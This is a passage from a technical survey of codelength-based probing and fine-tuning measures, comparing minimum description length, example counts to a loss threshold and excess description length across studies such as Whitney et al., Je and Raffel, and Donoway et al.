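3. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original sentence does.

A perfect probe would measure how well a sentence determines its tags. This is a property of the language, so the result would be the same for any model that loses no information about the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to estimate information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, since learning words is largely memorization.

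Real probes fell short of this ideal in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, which compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a model that gives each word one vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than the word alone. But in six of 11 languages, the estimated information about part-of-speech tags was slightly lower for BERT than for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to finite training data and accepted that BERT may make information easier to extract. They called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but did not propose one.

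Codelength provides such a definition for a given learner. If two representations both keep all the information in the sentence, the labels have the same entropy H given either one, and any difference in expected codelength comes from the learner's imperfect predictions. For example, encrypting every sentence would leave H unchanged, since the cipher is reversible. But a probe could not break the cipher, so its codelength would be about the same as with no input.

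The objection does affect how to read the ELMo results. Layer 0 leaves out the context, so H is higher there than in layer 1, and the difference between their codelengths reflects both missing information and ease of extraction. The randomized layers probably lose almost no information, so the comparison between trained and randomized models mostly reflects ease of extraction.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes to define ease by how much information a Bayesian learner can extract from a limited number of examples. It contrasts this with codelength, which it treats as a measure of probe size. That description fits the variational code better than the online code. The online code adds up how well a learner predicts each label from a limited number of earlier examples, so it is closer to the Bayesian definition than the contrast suggests.

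In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) criticize the use of one probe for every representation. They score each pairing of a representation and a probe by its Bayesian evidence, the probability that it assigns to all the labels before training. The negative logarithm of the evidence is the codelength of a Bayesian mixture code. For each representation, they then keep the probe with the highest evidence. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never scored better than pretrained ones. Probes with hidden layers usually beat linear ones on tasks that involved labeling words or the grammatical links between them. On Turkish words, fastText beat BERT at every property they tested. They attribute this to fastText's use of word fragments, since Turkish builds words from many suffixes.

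As with switching between learners, keeping only the best probe makes the score less useful for predicting what one particular training procedure will learn.

### Codelength probes since 2020

Later researchers have mostly adopted codelength as a more robust replacement for accuracy. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender information, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses it in evaluating methods that mark the parts of an input that influenced a model's answer. Codelength has not replaced the older approach of control tasks and selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents as a baseline for probes.

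Many of these studies report the compression score instead of the number of bits. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which looks for features of speech sounds in models of word formation, uses the score to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. But the score, like the average codelength per example, depends on dataset size. In the opening section's multiple-choice example, the score is 3.9 for 100 examples and 7.2 for 1,000. Changing the dataset size can also reverse the ranking of two representations.

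Control tasks also differ in ways that change what their results mean. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies a prequential probe with replay to Chronos, a time-series model, and requires the code for the control task to be about as long as a uniform code, or longer. The ELMo probes would fail this test badly, since the code for the random tags in layer 0 was only about 6% of the uniform length. Each word keeps its random tag, so a probe can memorize the tag and reuse it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, and questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone.

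Other researchers use a long codelength as evidence that information has been removed. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers to hide attributes such as an author's race or gender, and measured success partly by how much the codelength of those attributes rose. But a codelength is only an upper bound on complexity, so a better probe might still recover the attribute with a shorter codelength. A long codelength is therefore weaker evidence that information is absent than a short one is that it is present.

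Accuracy may be enough for some comparisons. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) used ordinary probes rather than codelength probes to compare versions of a model with different numbers of weights removed. They cite another team's finding that the two kinds of probe showed the same trends when pretraining data increased.

Neither measure shows that a model uses the information a probe finds. The Chronos study notes this and follows its probes with a test that erases a property from the vectors, so that no linear probe can recover it.

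### From a new probe to a fine-tuned model

Yogatama and colleagues had already used online codelength in 2019 to measure how quickly whole models learn a task. They used the SQuAD questions described in the opening section and MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT's code was shorter than ELMo's on both datasets, at 102.4 versus 113.0 kilobits on SQuAD and 89.3 versus 132.2 kilobits on MNLI.

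Codelength and final performance usually agreed, but a model that predicts well early in training can have a shorter codelength than one with a higher final score. For example, ELMo with extra training on other labeled tasks had a codelength of 54.5 kilobits on SQuAD, about half that of BERT without that training, although its final F1 score was lower (82.3 against 86.5).

The absolute totals are harder to trust. Yogatama and colleagues describe encoding the first 40,000 MNLI labels uniformly over three classes, which takes 63.4 kilobits. That leaves only about 26 kilobits of BERT's published total for the other 360,000 labels. Whenever the model's top answer is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most one half and takes at least one bit. Even with an error rate of 15%, which would be good for BERT on this task, those 360,000 labels would take at least 54 kilobits. The published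 totals must depend on some detail missing from the description.

A new probe starts with random weights, so its first labels take about as many bits as under a uniform code, even if the language model represents the property perfectly. In the SQuAD experiment, researchers instead fine-tuned the whole model. BERT with the extra training reached an F1 score of 62.9 before it trained on any SQuAD examples, so its first labels took fewer bits. If a model already performs a behavior fully, its learning curve is flat from the start, and almost all of its codelength is noise.

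Fine-tuning also changes the representations, while a probe uses fixed ones. The codelength from fine-tuning can therefore differ greatly from a probe's. For example, a probe may encode part-of-speech tags at a tenth of a bit per word using a language model's vectors, but the model may never have produced a tag as output, so fine-tuning would have to teach it to do so.

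## Codelength compared with the number of examples needed to reach a threshold

Researchers who fine-tune language models more often report how many examples a model needed to learn a behavior than the codelength in bits. The number of examples is easier to explain, and easier to budget for because someone usually has to write or label each one. Both measures come from the same learning curve, but they can rank behaviors differently.

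The example count to threshold, n_ε, is the smallest n at which the expected loss L(n) is at most ε. Whitney and colleagues recommend both this count and SDL with a tolerance instead of raw codelength. With either measure, the researcher decides in advance what loss counts as having learned the behavior. Once there is enough data to reach that loss, adding more doesn't change either measure.

### Two measurements from one curve

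On a graph of the learning curve, ε is a horizontal line. The example count is the point where the curve reaches the line, and SDL with tolerance ε is the area between the curve and the line up to that point. If the expected loss never rises during training,

SDL(ε) = codelength of the first n_ε labels − ε × n_ε.

SDL is therefore the example count multiplied by the average surplus loss per example. Suppose a model's loss on one behavior is 1 bit per label for 100 examples and then falls below ε = 0.1. On a second behavior, its loss is 0.15 bits per label for 100 examples and then also falls below 0.1. Both behaviors have an example count of 100, but the surplus is 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits for the first and 100 × 0.05 = 5 bits for the second. A model that guesses blindly on a yes-or-no question has a loss of 1 bit. At 0.15 bits, the model typically gives the correct answer a probability of about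 0.9, so it had little left to learn on the second behavior.

Dividing the same area into thin horizontal strips gives another way to calculate it. The strip at height t is n_t examples long, so

SDL(ε) = ∫ n_t dt, with t running from ε up to the starting loss L(0).

SDL adds up the example counts for every threshold from the starting loss down to ε. If one behavior needs no more examples than another at each of these thresholds, its SDL can't be larger. The two measures can therefore rank a pair of behaviors in opposite orders only if the two behaviors' learning curves cross above ε.

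The count is also more sensitive to the choice of ε. The opening section's multiple-choice example, with a pretrained model, gives these values:

| Threshold ε (bits) | Example count | SDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 7 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 550 | 37 |
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 76 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 bits multiplies the number of examples needed by 5.5 but doesn't quite double SDL. The last SDL figure equals the EDL of the whole run because the final model's test loss is 0.20 bits.

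### Converting between examples and bits

A researcher who knows SDL and the starting loss can calculate a minimum for the example count. If the loss never rises, no example costs more than L(0) − ε above the threshold, so

n_ε ≥ SDL(ε) / (L(0) − ε).

A behavior with an SDL of 1,000 bits therefore takes at least 1,000 examples if the labels are "yes" or "no" and the model's loss starts at 1 bit per label. If each label is a paragraph that takes 200 bits at first, five or six examples might be enough. The number of examples has no maximum, because the loss can stay just above the threshold for any number of examples while adding almost no bits to the SDL.

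A power law gives an approximate conversion in both directions. Suppose the loss is L* + c × n^−α, with α between 0 and 1, as in the earlier discussion of baselines. Setting this equal to ε gives the count:

n_ε = (c / (ε − L*))^(1/α).

SDL is the area under the learnable part of the curve, minus the rectangle between L* and ε:

SDL(ε) ≈ c × n_ε^(1−α) / (1 − α) − (ε − L*) × n_ε.

At the threshold, c × n_ε^−α equals ε − L*. Substituting this into the area term gives

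SDL(ε) ≈ (α / (1 − α)) × (ε − L*) × n_ε.

The table applies the formula to three behaviors, each with a threshold 0.1 bits above L*.

| α | c (bits) | Example count | SDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 10,000 | 333 |
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 5,000 | 500 |

With c fixed at 1 bit, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies the number of examples needed by 100 but SDL by only 33, because each example before the threshold adds an average of 0.033 bits instead of 0.1. The behavior with c = 7.07 needs half as many examples as the one with α = 0.25, but its SDL is 50% higher. The two loss curves cross at about 2,500 examples, where both are 0.14 bits above L*.

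Behaviors with the same α and the same gap between ε and L* always rank in the same order under both measures, because SDL is then a fixed number of bits per example. Errors in L* affect the count more than SDL. If the true gap is 0.05 bits instead of 0.1, the count is 4 times as large and SDL is 2 times as large when α is 0.5. When α is 0.25, the count is 16 times as large and SDL is 8 times as large.

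### The parity example

Whitney and colleagues use a parity problem to show that dataset size can determine which representation looks better. Each input is a string of d binary digits, and the label is 1 if a hidden subset of those digits contains an odd number of ones. A learner receives either the raw string or a "noisy label", a single digit that equals the correct label except for occasional random errors.

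Suppose the strings have 100 digits and the noisy label is wrong 10% of the time. A learner that copies the noisy label is right 90% of the time from the start and never improves. If it gives the copied answer a probability of 0.9, each label takes an average of 0.47 bits to encode.

With the raw string, each example is an equation with 100 unknowns, one for each position that the rule might select. Gaussian elimination solves the equations once 100 of them are independent, which takes about 102 random strings on average. Until then, the best possible learner has to guess whenever an equation doesn't follow from earlier ones, and each guess adds 1 bit to the codelength. Equations that do follow add nothing, so the total stops at 100 bits.

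The learner predicts better with the raw string than with the noisy label from about 100 examples onward. But the noisy label gives the shorter codelength until about 213 examples, because the raw string's codelength includes the loss from early guesses. A researcher who compares codelengths at 150 examples would choose the noisy label, although the learner with the raw string already makes almost no mistakes.

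A threshold of 0.1 bits avoids this error. The raw string reaches it after about 103 examples, with an SDL of about 90 bits, and the noisy label never does. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the noisy label meets the threshold before any training, while the raw string still needs about 100 examples. The ranking now depends on ε instead of the size of the dataset. This is an improvement only if the researcher has a good reason for choosing a particular ε.

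The example also assumes a learner that can do Gaussian elimination. Ordinary gradient training usually fails on parity problems of this size, so a neural network would probably stay at chance accuracy on the raw string, and the noisy label would be better at any practical dataset size. Like the codelength, the number of examples needed measures difficulty for a particular learner.

### Results on digits and parts of speech

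Whitney and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real data by training probes to classify MNIST digits from three representations: the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the raw pixels, and eight numbers from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The threshold was 0.1 nats, and the table gives codelength and SDL in nats.

| Measure | Examples available | CIFAR-10 network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
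|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength | 60 | 122.8 | 147.3 | 93.8 |
| Codelength | 31,936 | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| SDL | 31,936 | 260.6 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| Example count | 31,936 | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

The autoencoder gave the shortest codelength with 60 examples, but with 31,936 the CIFAR-10 network's codelength was less than half that of either alternative. SDL and the example count gave no ranking at 60 examples because even the lowest loss, 0.70 nats, was still above the threshold. Whitney and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a ranking from so few examples would have been premature. They accept, though, that performance on the available data may be the right criterion if no more data will ever exist.

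At the larger size, the CIFAR-10 network did better than the raw pixels on both measures, by a factor of 7 in SDL and 9.4 in examples. The factor of 9.4 is imprecise because Whitney and colleagues measured the loss at only 20 dataset sizes, each about 57% larger than the one before, and reported the first size at which it was below the threshold. The true count could be anywhere from about 2,170 to 3,395 for the CIFAR-10 network and from about 20,400 to 31,936 for the pixels, so the true ratio could be as low as 6 or as high as 15. The wide spacing between sizes also makes SDL too large, for the same reason that encoding in blocks lengthens a codelength.

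The count also ranked the pixels ahead of the autoencoder, but their order by SDL was still undetermined. The autoencoder's SDL was at least 1,705 nats, so it could still be below the pixels' 1,837. If the autoencoder's loss stayed at 0.13 nats, its last measured value, its SDL would exceed the pixels' after roughly 4,400 more examples.

The other experiment reused Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task, with probes on the three layers of ELMo. The threshold was again 0.1 nats.

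| Measure | Labels available | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength | 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Codelength | 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| SDL | 474,838 | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Example count | 474,838 | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 had the shortest codelength for 461 labels and the longest for 474,838, probably because a probe on layer 0 quickly learns the most common tag for each frequent word but can never use the rest of the sentence.

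Layer 1 did better than layer 2 on all three measures at the larger size, but by different amounts. Layer 2's raw codelength was 24% higher, its SDL was 2.6 times as high, and it needed twice as many examples. The raw codelengths were closer together because most of each total lay below the threshold. The factor of two in examples is again uncertain. Whitney and colleagues started with ten dataset sizes, each about 3.6 times the one before, and then searched once more with ten sizes around the point where the loss crossed the threshold. The final losses were 0.08 nats for layer 1 and 0.09 for layer 2. Both are so close to the threshold that a small error in the loss could move the crossing by many thousands of labels.

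The SDL figures for ELMo also need some caution. Layer 0's loss stayed above the threshold, so its SDL should equal its codelength minus 0.1 nats per label. For 461 labels, the difference should be 46 nats, but the published difference is 406. The SDL and codelength probably come from different ways of adding up the loss curve. The corresponding figures for MNIST are consistent.

A precise count can take a lot of training. Whitney and colleagues describe a search that, with high probability, does not report a count below the true one. For a threshold of 0.1, 95% confidence and three rounds of search, their formula requires about 1,400 independent training sets at every size tested, but their experiments used eight runs per size for MNIST and four for ELMo.

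### When a count is the better measure

Calculating a codelength requires the probability that the model gives to a target output, while counting examples works with any score that improves with more data. Whitney and colleagues give 95% accuracy as a natural target. Being able to choose the score helps when a behavior has many acceptable outputs, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. To count examples, a researcher can run the tests on whatever the model writes. To calculate a codelength, the researcher has to pick one reference program, and many of the bits will specify variable names and layout that are irrelevant to the tests. Some companies also don't release their models' token probabilities, so codelength can't be measured directly for those models.

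An accuracy threshold is also unaffected by overconfidence. In the opening section's example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9 has the same accuracy, but its loss is 0.68 bits instead of 0.47, so it fails to meet a loss threshold of 0.5 bits. This advantage comes from using accuracy rather than from counting examples, since a count based on loss is as sensitive to calibration as a codelength is.

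The strongest practical argument for example counts is labeling cost. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) treat the cost of adapting a model as a price per labeled example plus a fixed price per training run. Anyone hiring annotators needs the example count to calculate this cost, and a codelength can't replace it.

### When bits are the better measure

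A codelength includes the loss on every example, so it can differ between behaviors that reach a threshold after the same number of examples. The codelength of a label is also the sum of the codelengths of its parts. In the earlier format example, learning the format contributes 100 bits to the codelength and learning the capability contributes 1,000. The total loss falls to 0.1 bits after 950 examples whether or not the model knew the format from the start. The number of examples is therefore the better measure if the format is a nuisance, while the codelength is better for measuring everything the model had to learn.

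Examples also vary greatly in length. Scale or Reason, a research project on training small language models, reports that reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before its answer) are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary instruction-tuning outputs. A hundred traces and a hundred one-word answers both count as a hundred examples, although the traces may take thousands of times as many bits. Dividing the number of bits by the number of scored tokens, as Donoway and colleagues do with one version of EDL, makes such datasets easier to compare. Counting tokens instead of examples would also account for length, but it would still treat a predictable token and a surprising one as equal.

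Donoway and colleagues argue that neither the number of examples nor the raw codelength cleanly shows whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. They therefore look at how EDL changes with dataset size.

### Example counts for fine-tuned language models

Je and Raffel provide some of the broadest evidence on how many examples a model needs to reach a threshold. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, ranging from sorting bank customers' questions to spotting adverse drug reactions. For each task they trained separate models on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples. They put accuracy on a scale from 0%, the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, to 100%, the higher of human accuracy and the best accuracy they observed.

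The paper reports the average number of labels a researcher would waste by buying 5,000 for every task. Subtracting that number from 5,000 gives the average number needed to reach each target.

| Target | Average example count |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1,140 |
| 80% | 1,791 |
| 90% | 2,398 |
| 95% | 3,301 |

Raising the target from 70% to 95% almost tripled the number of examples needed, so saying that a task "takes 1,000 examples" means little without the target. Sometimes the number is unknown because the model never reached the target. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the model was still below about 75% of human level after 10,000 examples.

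The count is unreliable when accuracy improves only slightly. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy rose only from 85% to 90%, so the 70% and 90% targets were one percentage point of accuracy apart. When Je and Raffel repeated their experiments with other random seeds, the median change in accuracy was between about 1 and 3 points, depending on the size of the training set. Noise of that size could easily move the count on BoolQ from one end of the grid to the other.

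Je and Raffel's main measure is the average height of the accuracy curve, so it uses more than one point, as a codelength does. But they plot the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, which gives the step from 50 to 100 examples the same weight as the step from 2,500 to 5,000. In a codelength, the later step has correspondingly more weight because it contains 50 times as many labels. BoolQ had the lowest score of the 30 tasks, meaning that the model needed the most data to make most of its possible progress on that task. Its SDL might still be modest, because the model answered most of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning.

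A researcher can also estimate the number of examples needed before labeling a full dataset. Je and Raffel take 32 labeled examples on which the model has low confidence and compare the weight changes that training on each would produce. When the changes point in similar directions, the model usually learns the task from less data. For the 90% target, this method resulted in an average of 701 unnecessary labels per task, compared with 2,602 from buying 5,000 labels every time. It also needed one extra training run on average.

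Counting the examples needed to reach a threshold works best when performance never gets worse with more data. He, Shafique and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, when they trained two small models on reasoning traces for programming problems. With 1,000 traces, both models' scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, fell by more than half. With 10,000 traces, the scores were about 50% above where they started, and with 30,000 they were higher again. If the target is the starting score, the example count is zero, even though a model trained on 1,000 examples would score less than half the target. Je and Raffel carry forward the best earlier score when performance falls, which would hide this drop.

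Part of the fall may reflect the amount of training rather than the number of examples. He et al. trained for five passes in batches of 128, so the models received about 40 updates with 1,000 traces and about 1,170 with 30,000. After training on 1,000 traces, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, finished only 18% of its responses within the length limit. The loss on new traces could have been falling the whole time, in which case a count based on loss would show steady progress.

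The same study shows how much the choice of examples matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.126 before training, 0.137 after training on 4,000 hard problems, and 0.179 after training on 4,000 easier ones. Whether the solutions were correct made almost no difference. The model scored 0.185 after training on 6,000 correct solutions and 0.182 after training on 6,000 incorrect ones. A codelength would not necessarily explain these results either, because it measures how hard the traces are to predict, not how much they help with new problems.

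A model's loss can also improve when its task score doesn't. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 reasoning traces were enough to recover much of the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-parameter model. Versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, although their validation loss improved. For these smaller models, the loss could reach its threshold within 29 examples while the reasoning score never reached its own.

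A small number of examples can contain a lot of information. Suppose each of 29 traces has 5,000 tokens and each token takes half a bit to encode. Together they take 72,500 bits, while 5,000 yes-or-no labels take at most 5,000 bits if the model does no worse than guessing. Much of the larger total may be unpredictable wording, which a baseline would remove, but the example count doesn't show how much. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can unlock a large share of a model's best performance. The example count would be one in that case, and also if a single long example supplied thousands of bits.

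Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who measure program length at a target score, cite an earlier finding that 1,000 examples can make a pretrained model follow instructions well. In their experiments, they convert training sets into bits by having the model compress each batch before training on it. Researchers who report only the number of examples could allow a rough conversion to bits by also publishing the average loss per label before training. If the loss never rises, SDL is at most the number of examples multiplied by the difference between that starting loss and the threshold.

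## Codelengths measured when language models are fine-tuned

Researchers have taken two approaches to measuring, in bits, how much information it takes to get a new behavior from a pretrained language model. In the first, they measure how much a model learns from its training examples to judge whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. In the second, they look for the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to a chosen score.

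### Two patterns in excess description length

Donoway and colleagues set out the theory and summarized the experiments in January 2026, and *Bits That Count* presents the results. Both use excess description length (EDL), which is the prequential codelength minus the product of the number of examples and the final model's test loss. To measure EDL, researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model until it stops improving on a validation set, and take the test loss from the best checkpoint. They divide EDL by the number of label tokens scored to get EDL per token.

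Repeating this at many dataset sizes gives a curve. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per token to fall steadily in elicitation as the dataset grows. In teaching, they expect it to rise first and fall only after the model has learned most of what the task requires. They also expect total EDL, relative to the improvement, to be small in elicitation and large in teaching.

The multiple-choice example from the opening section shows both patterns. The figures below come from its two learning curves and are per example. EDL per token has the same shape if the average label length is the same at every dataset size.

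| Examples | EDL per example, pretrained weights (bits) | EDL per example, random weights (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

After 1,000 examples, the network with random weights has a total EDL of 45 bits and the pretrained model has 76. But the pretrained model's loss fell by 1.3 bits per label, while the other network's fell by 0.1. The network with random weights therefore needed nearly eight times as much information per bit of improvement.

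Donoway and colleagues report that the patterns held on arithmetic and reasoning tasks for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count* adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It finds that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases needed only a few bits from a single example.

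The EDL is only a "few bits" partly because of how it is defined. With one training example, the average loss on the first pass is the starting loss, so expected EDL equals the whole improvement in loss. If the model's loss on a short answer starts at 3 bits, one example can't have an expected EDL above 3 bits, however much the model learns from it. The surprising part of the result is how much performance improved after one example.

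### The coverage model

Donoway and colleagues explain the rising phase with a model based on the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. Their model assumes that a task consists of K separate concepts and that each example tests one of them at random. A label takes Δ extra bits to encode until the language model has seen its concept once, and no extra bits afterward.

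After n examples, the model has still not seen a fraction of about e^(−n/K) of the concepts, so each new label takes an average of Δ × e^(−n/K) extra bits. The extra bits so far add up to Δ for every concept seen, or KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)) in total. EDL subtracts the final model's remaining loss from every label, which leaves

EDL = Δ × [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n × e^(−n/K)].

When n is much smaller than K, this is approximately Δn²/(2K), so EDL per example grows in proportion to n. Early in training, encoding each new fact takes many bits, but the final model predicts the facts nearly as poorly as the initial model did, so EDL counts most of those bits as noise. When n is much larger than K, total EDL levels off at KΔ and EDL per example falls in proportion to 1/n.

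The earlier example of 1,000 facts at 10 bits each fits this model.

| Examples | Facts seen | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 47 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2,642 | 2.64 |
| 1,793 | 83% | 5,350 | 2.98 |
| 6,908 | 99.9% | 9,921 | 1.44 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 0.10 |

The paper's main text and appendix disagree about where the curve turns. The main text places the transition near K ln K examples (about 6,900 for 1,000 facts), when the model has seen almost every fact. The appendix correctly derives a peak in EDL per example at about 1.79K examples. By K ln K examples, EDL per example has already fallen to about half its peak. The main text also states that total EDL accelerates as n approaches K ln K. But by the formula, each new example adds about Δ(n/K)e^(−n/K) bits, which is largest at n = K. The acceleration therefore ends after about 1,000 examples,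 when the model has seen only 63% of the facts.

### When the curve rises and when it falls

The coverage model gives one learning curve that produces a rise, but the same calculation works for any smooth curve. For a single pass through the data, EDL per example is the average loss so far minus the current loss L(n). Differentiating this shows that it rises exactly when

−n × L′(n) > EDL/n,

where L′(n) is the slope of the learning curve. The left side measures how quickly the loss falls for each proportional increase in data. EDL per example therefore rises when the loss is falling faster, on this scale, than its history so far would suggest.

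A loss curve that follows a power law never meets this condition. If the loss is L* + c × n^−α, with α between 0 and 1, the left side is αc × n^−α and the right side is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − α). EDL per example therefore falls at every dataset size, even if learning is extremely slow. With α = 0.1, doubling the data removes only 7% of the learnable loss, yet the curve would look like elicitation.

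Teaching can produce a falling curve even when the model starts with none of the facts it needs. Suppose the kth most common fact comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k², so the most common one accounts for 61% of the questions. A question about a fact still takes 10 extra bits to encode until the model has seen that fact. EDL per example is then 4.0 bits with one example, 1.8 with ten, 0.6 with 100 and 0.2 with 1,000. The rising phase in the coverage model depends on all the concepts being about equally common.

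Elicitation can also produce a rise in EDL per example. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate increases from near zero. If this keeps the loss flat for the first 100 examples, EDL per example is zero at that point and rises when the loss drops, even if the model already had the ability. For a behavior with K = 20 in the coverage formula, EDL per example peaks after about 36 examples, so a study whose smallest dataset has 50 examples would show only the fall. Learning an answer format can also add a fall at the start of a teaching curve, as explained earlier.

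### Pre-teaching and shuffled labels

The best evidence for the two regimes comes from an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues first trained a model on a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measured EDL on the target task. The earlier training reduced the information thresholds for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the EDL curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern.

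The change in the shape of the EDL-per-example curve is more informative than the reduction in bits. Suppose pre-teaching gives the model 900 of the 1,000 equally common facts in the coverage example. Total EDL falls from 10,000 bits to 1,000, but each missing fact still comes up only once in 1,000 questions. EDL per example therefore still rises to a peak at about 1,793 examples, at a tenth of the height. Under these assumptions, teaching only some of the facts can't turn a rising curve into a falling one. A general skill could, if it let the model solve all the remaining problems after a few examples had shown how the task was posed.

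Teaching the model multiplication beforehand still takes bits, but the EDL of the target task no longer includes them because the skill is already in the starting weights. The experiment shows that prior training reduces the bits needed for later training, but the total for both stages might not be lower.

The experiments also include a control that shuffles the labels between examples, keeping their format and frequencies but removing their connection to the inputs. EDL fell to nearly zero in this control, so it does not simply measure how much training took place. The result also suggests that learning the format contributed little to EDL, although overconfidence from memorizing the labels could have canceled out a positive contribution.

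### Do the signatures define the two regimes or test them?

If a researcher calls a task "elicitation" because its EDL per token falls, then EDL per token falls in elicitation by definition. To test the signatures, the researcher needs another way of knowing whether the model already had the ability. Pre-teaching is one way, because the experimenter decides what the model learns beforehand. Restricting the pretraining set is another. If TinyStories-1B learned only from simple children's stories, as its name suggests, it is very unlikely to have a hidden ability to multiply large numbers. A prompt can also help, because if a short instruction raises the score without changing any weights, the model must already have had most of the ability.

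Donoway and colleagues present the signatures as testable predictions, which passed a real test in the pre-teaching experiment. *Bits That Count* goes further and concludes that the patterns reliably distinguish elicitation from teaching. That may be true of the models and tasks in the experiments, but it is too strong as a general rule, because teaching can produce a falling curve when the facts are uneven, and elicitation can produce a rising one when it starts slowly.

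An evaluator with a released model usually doesn't know what was in its pretraining data and can't test what changes when an ability is removed. The shape of the curve is then weak evidence of whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it. A large improvement from very few bits or examples is more useful evidence, and it is enough for many safety questions. If 20 examples produce a dangerous behavior, the risk is much the same whether fine-tuning elicited the behavior or taught it very quickly.

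### Bits per trainable parameter

EDL can also be divided by the number of trainable parameters. This matters for methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additional matrices called adapters. For a weight matrix with d₁ rows and d₂ columns, an adapter of rank r has r × (d₁ + d₂) parameters. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters, compared with almost 17 million in the full matrix.

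Donoway and colleagues report that adapters do markedly worse than full fine-tuning once EDL per trainable parameter passes a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. An adapter with 100,000 parameters would therefore start to do markedly worse at a total EDL of 1,000 to 10,000 bits in elicitation and above 100,000 bits in teaching. *Bits That Count* reports that these limits robustly predict when LoRA will underperform full fine-tuning.

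The lower threshold in elicitation is probably not a limit on storage. A parameter that can hold 1 bit when a model learns something new should be able to hold as much when fine-tuning elicits something the model already learned. Other estimates of storage are close to the teaching threshold. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) finds that language models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How much can language models memorize?* estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. The elicitation threshold is between 20 and 360 times lower than these figures.

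Donoway and colleagues attribute the difference to how little information elicitation requires, and they leave the theory behind the thresholds open. One possible explanation is that an adapter needs a minimum number of parameters to steer the model, however few bits it has to absorb. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the EDL of such a task were 100 bits, an adapter with 1,000 to 10,000 parameters would absorb 0.1 to 0.01 bits per parameter. Smaller adapters would do worse, so a researcher would observe a threshold in the reported range even though no parameter had reached its capacity.

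### The superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about program length

The other research program began with a dispute about what fine-tuning does. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use. Supporters have pointed out that a model can adapt to a new task with about 1,000 training examples, with changes to a tiny share of its parameters, or with only a well-designed prompt. Critics have replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more fine-tuning data.

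Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the two sides lacked a common definition. They propose the measure from the opening section, C(T_δ | θ), which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score δ on task T given a model's weights θ. The score is the program's average result over a probability distribution of inputs.

Without θ, the same definition gives the unconditional complexity C(T_δ). The difference between the unconditional and conditional complexities is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are complex on their own, but short programs can achieve high scores on them given a pretrained model.

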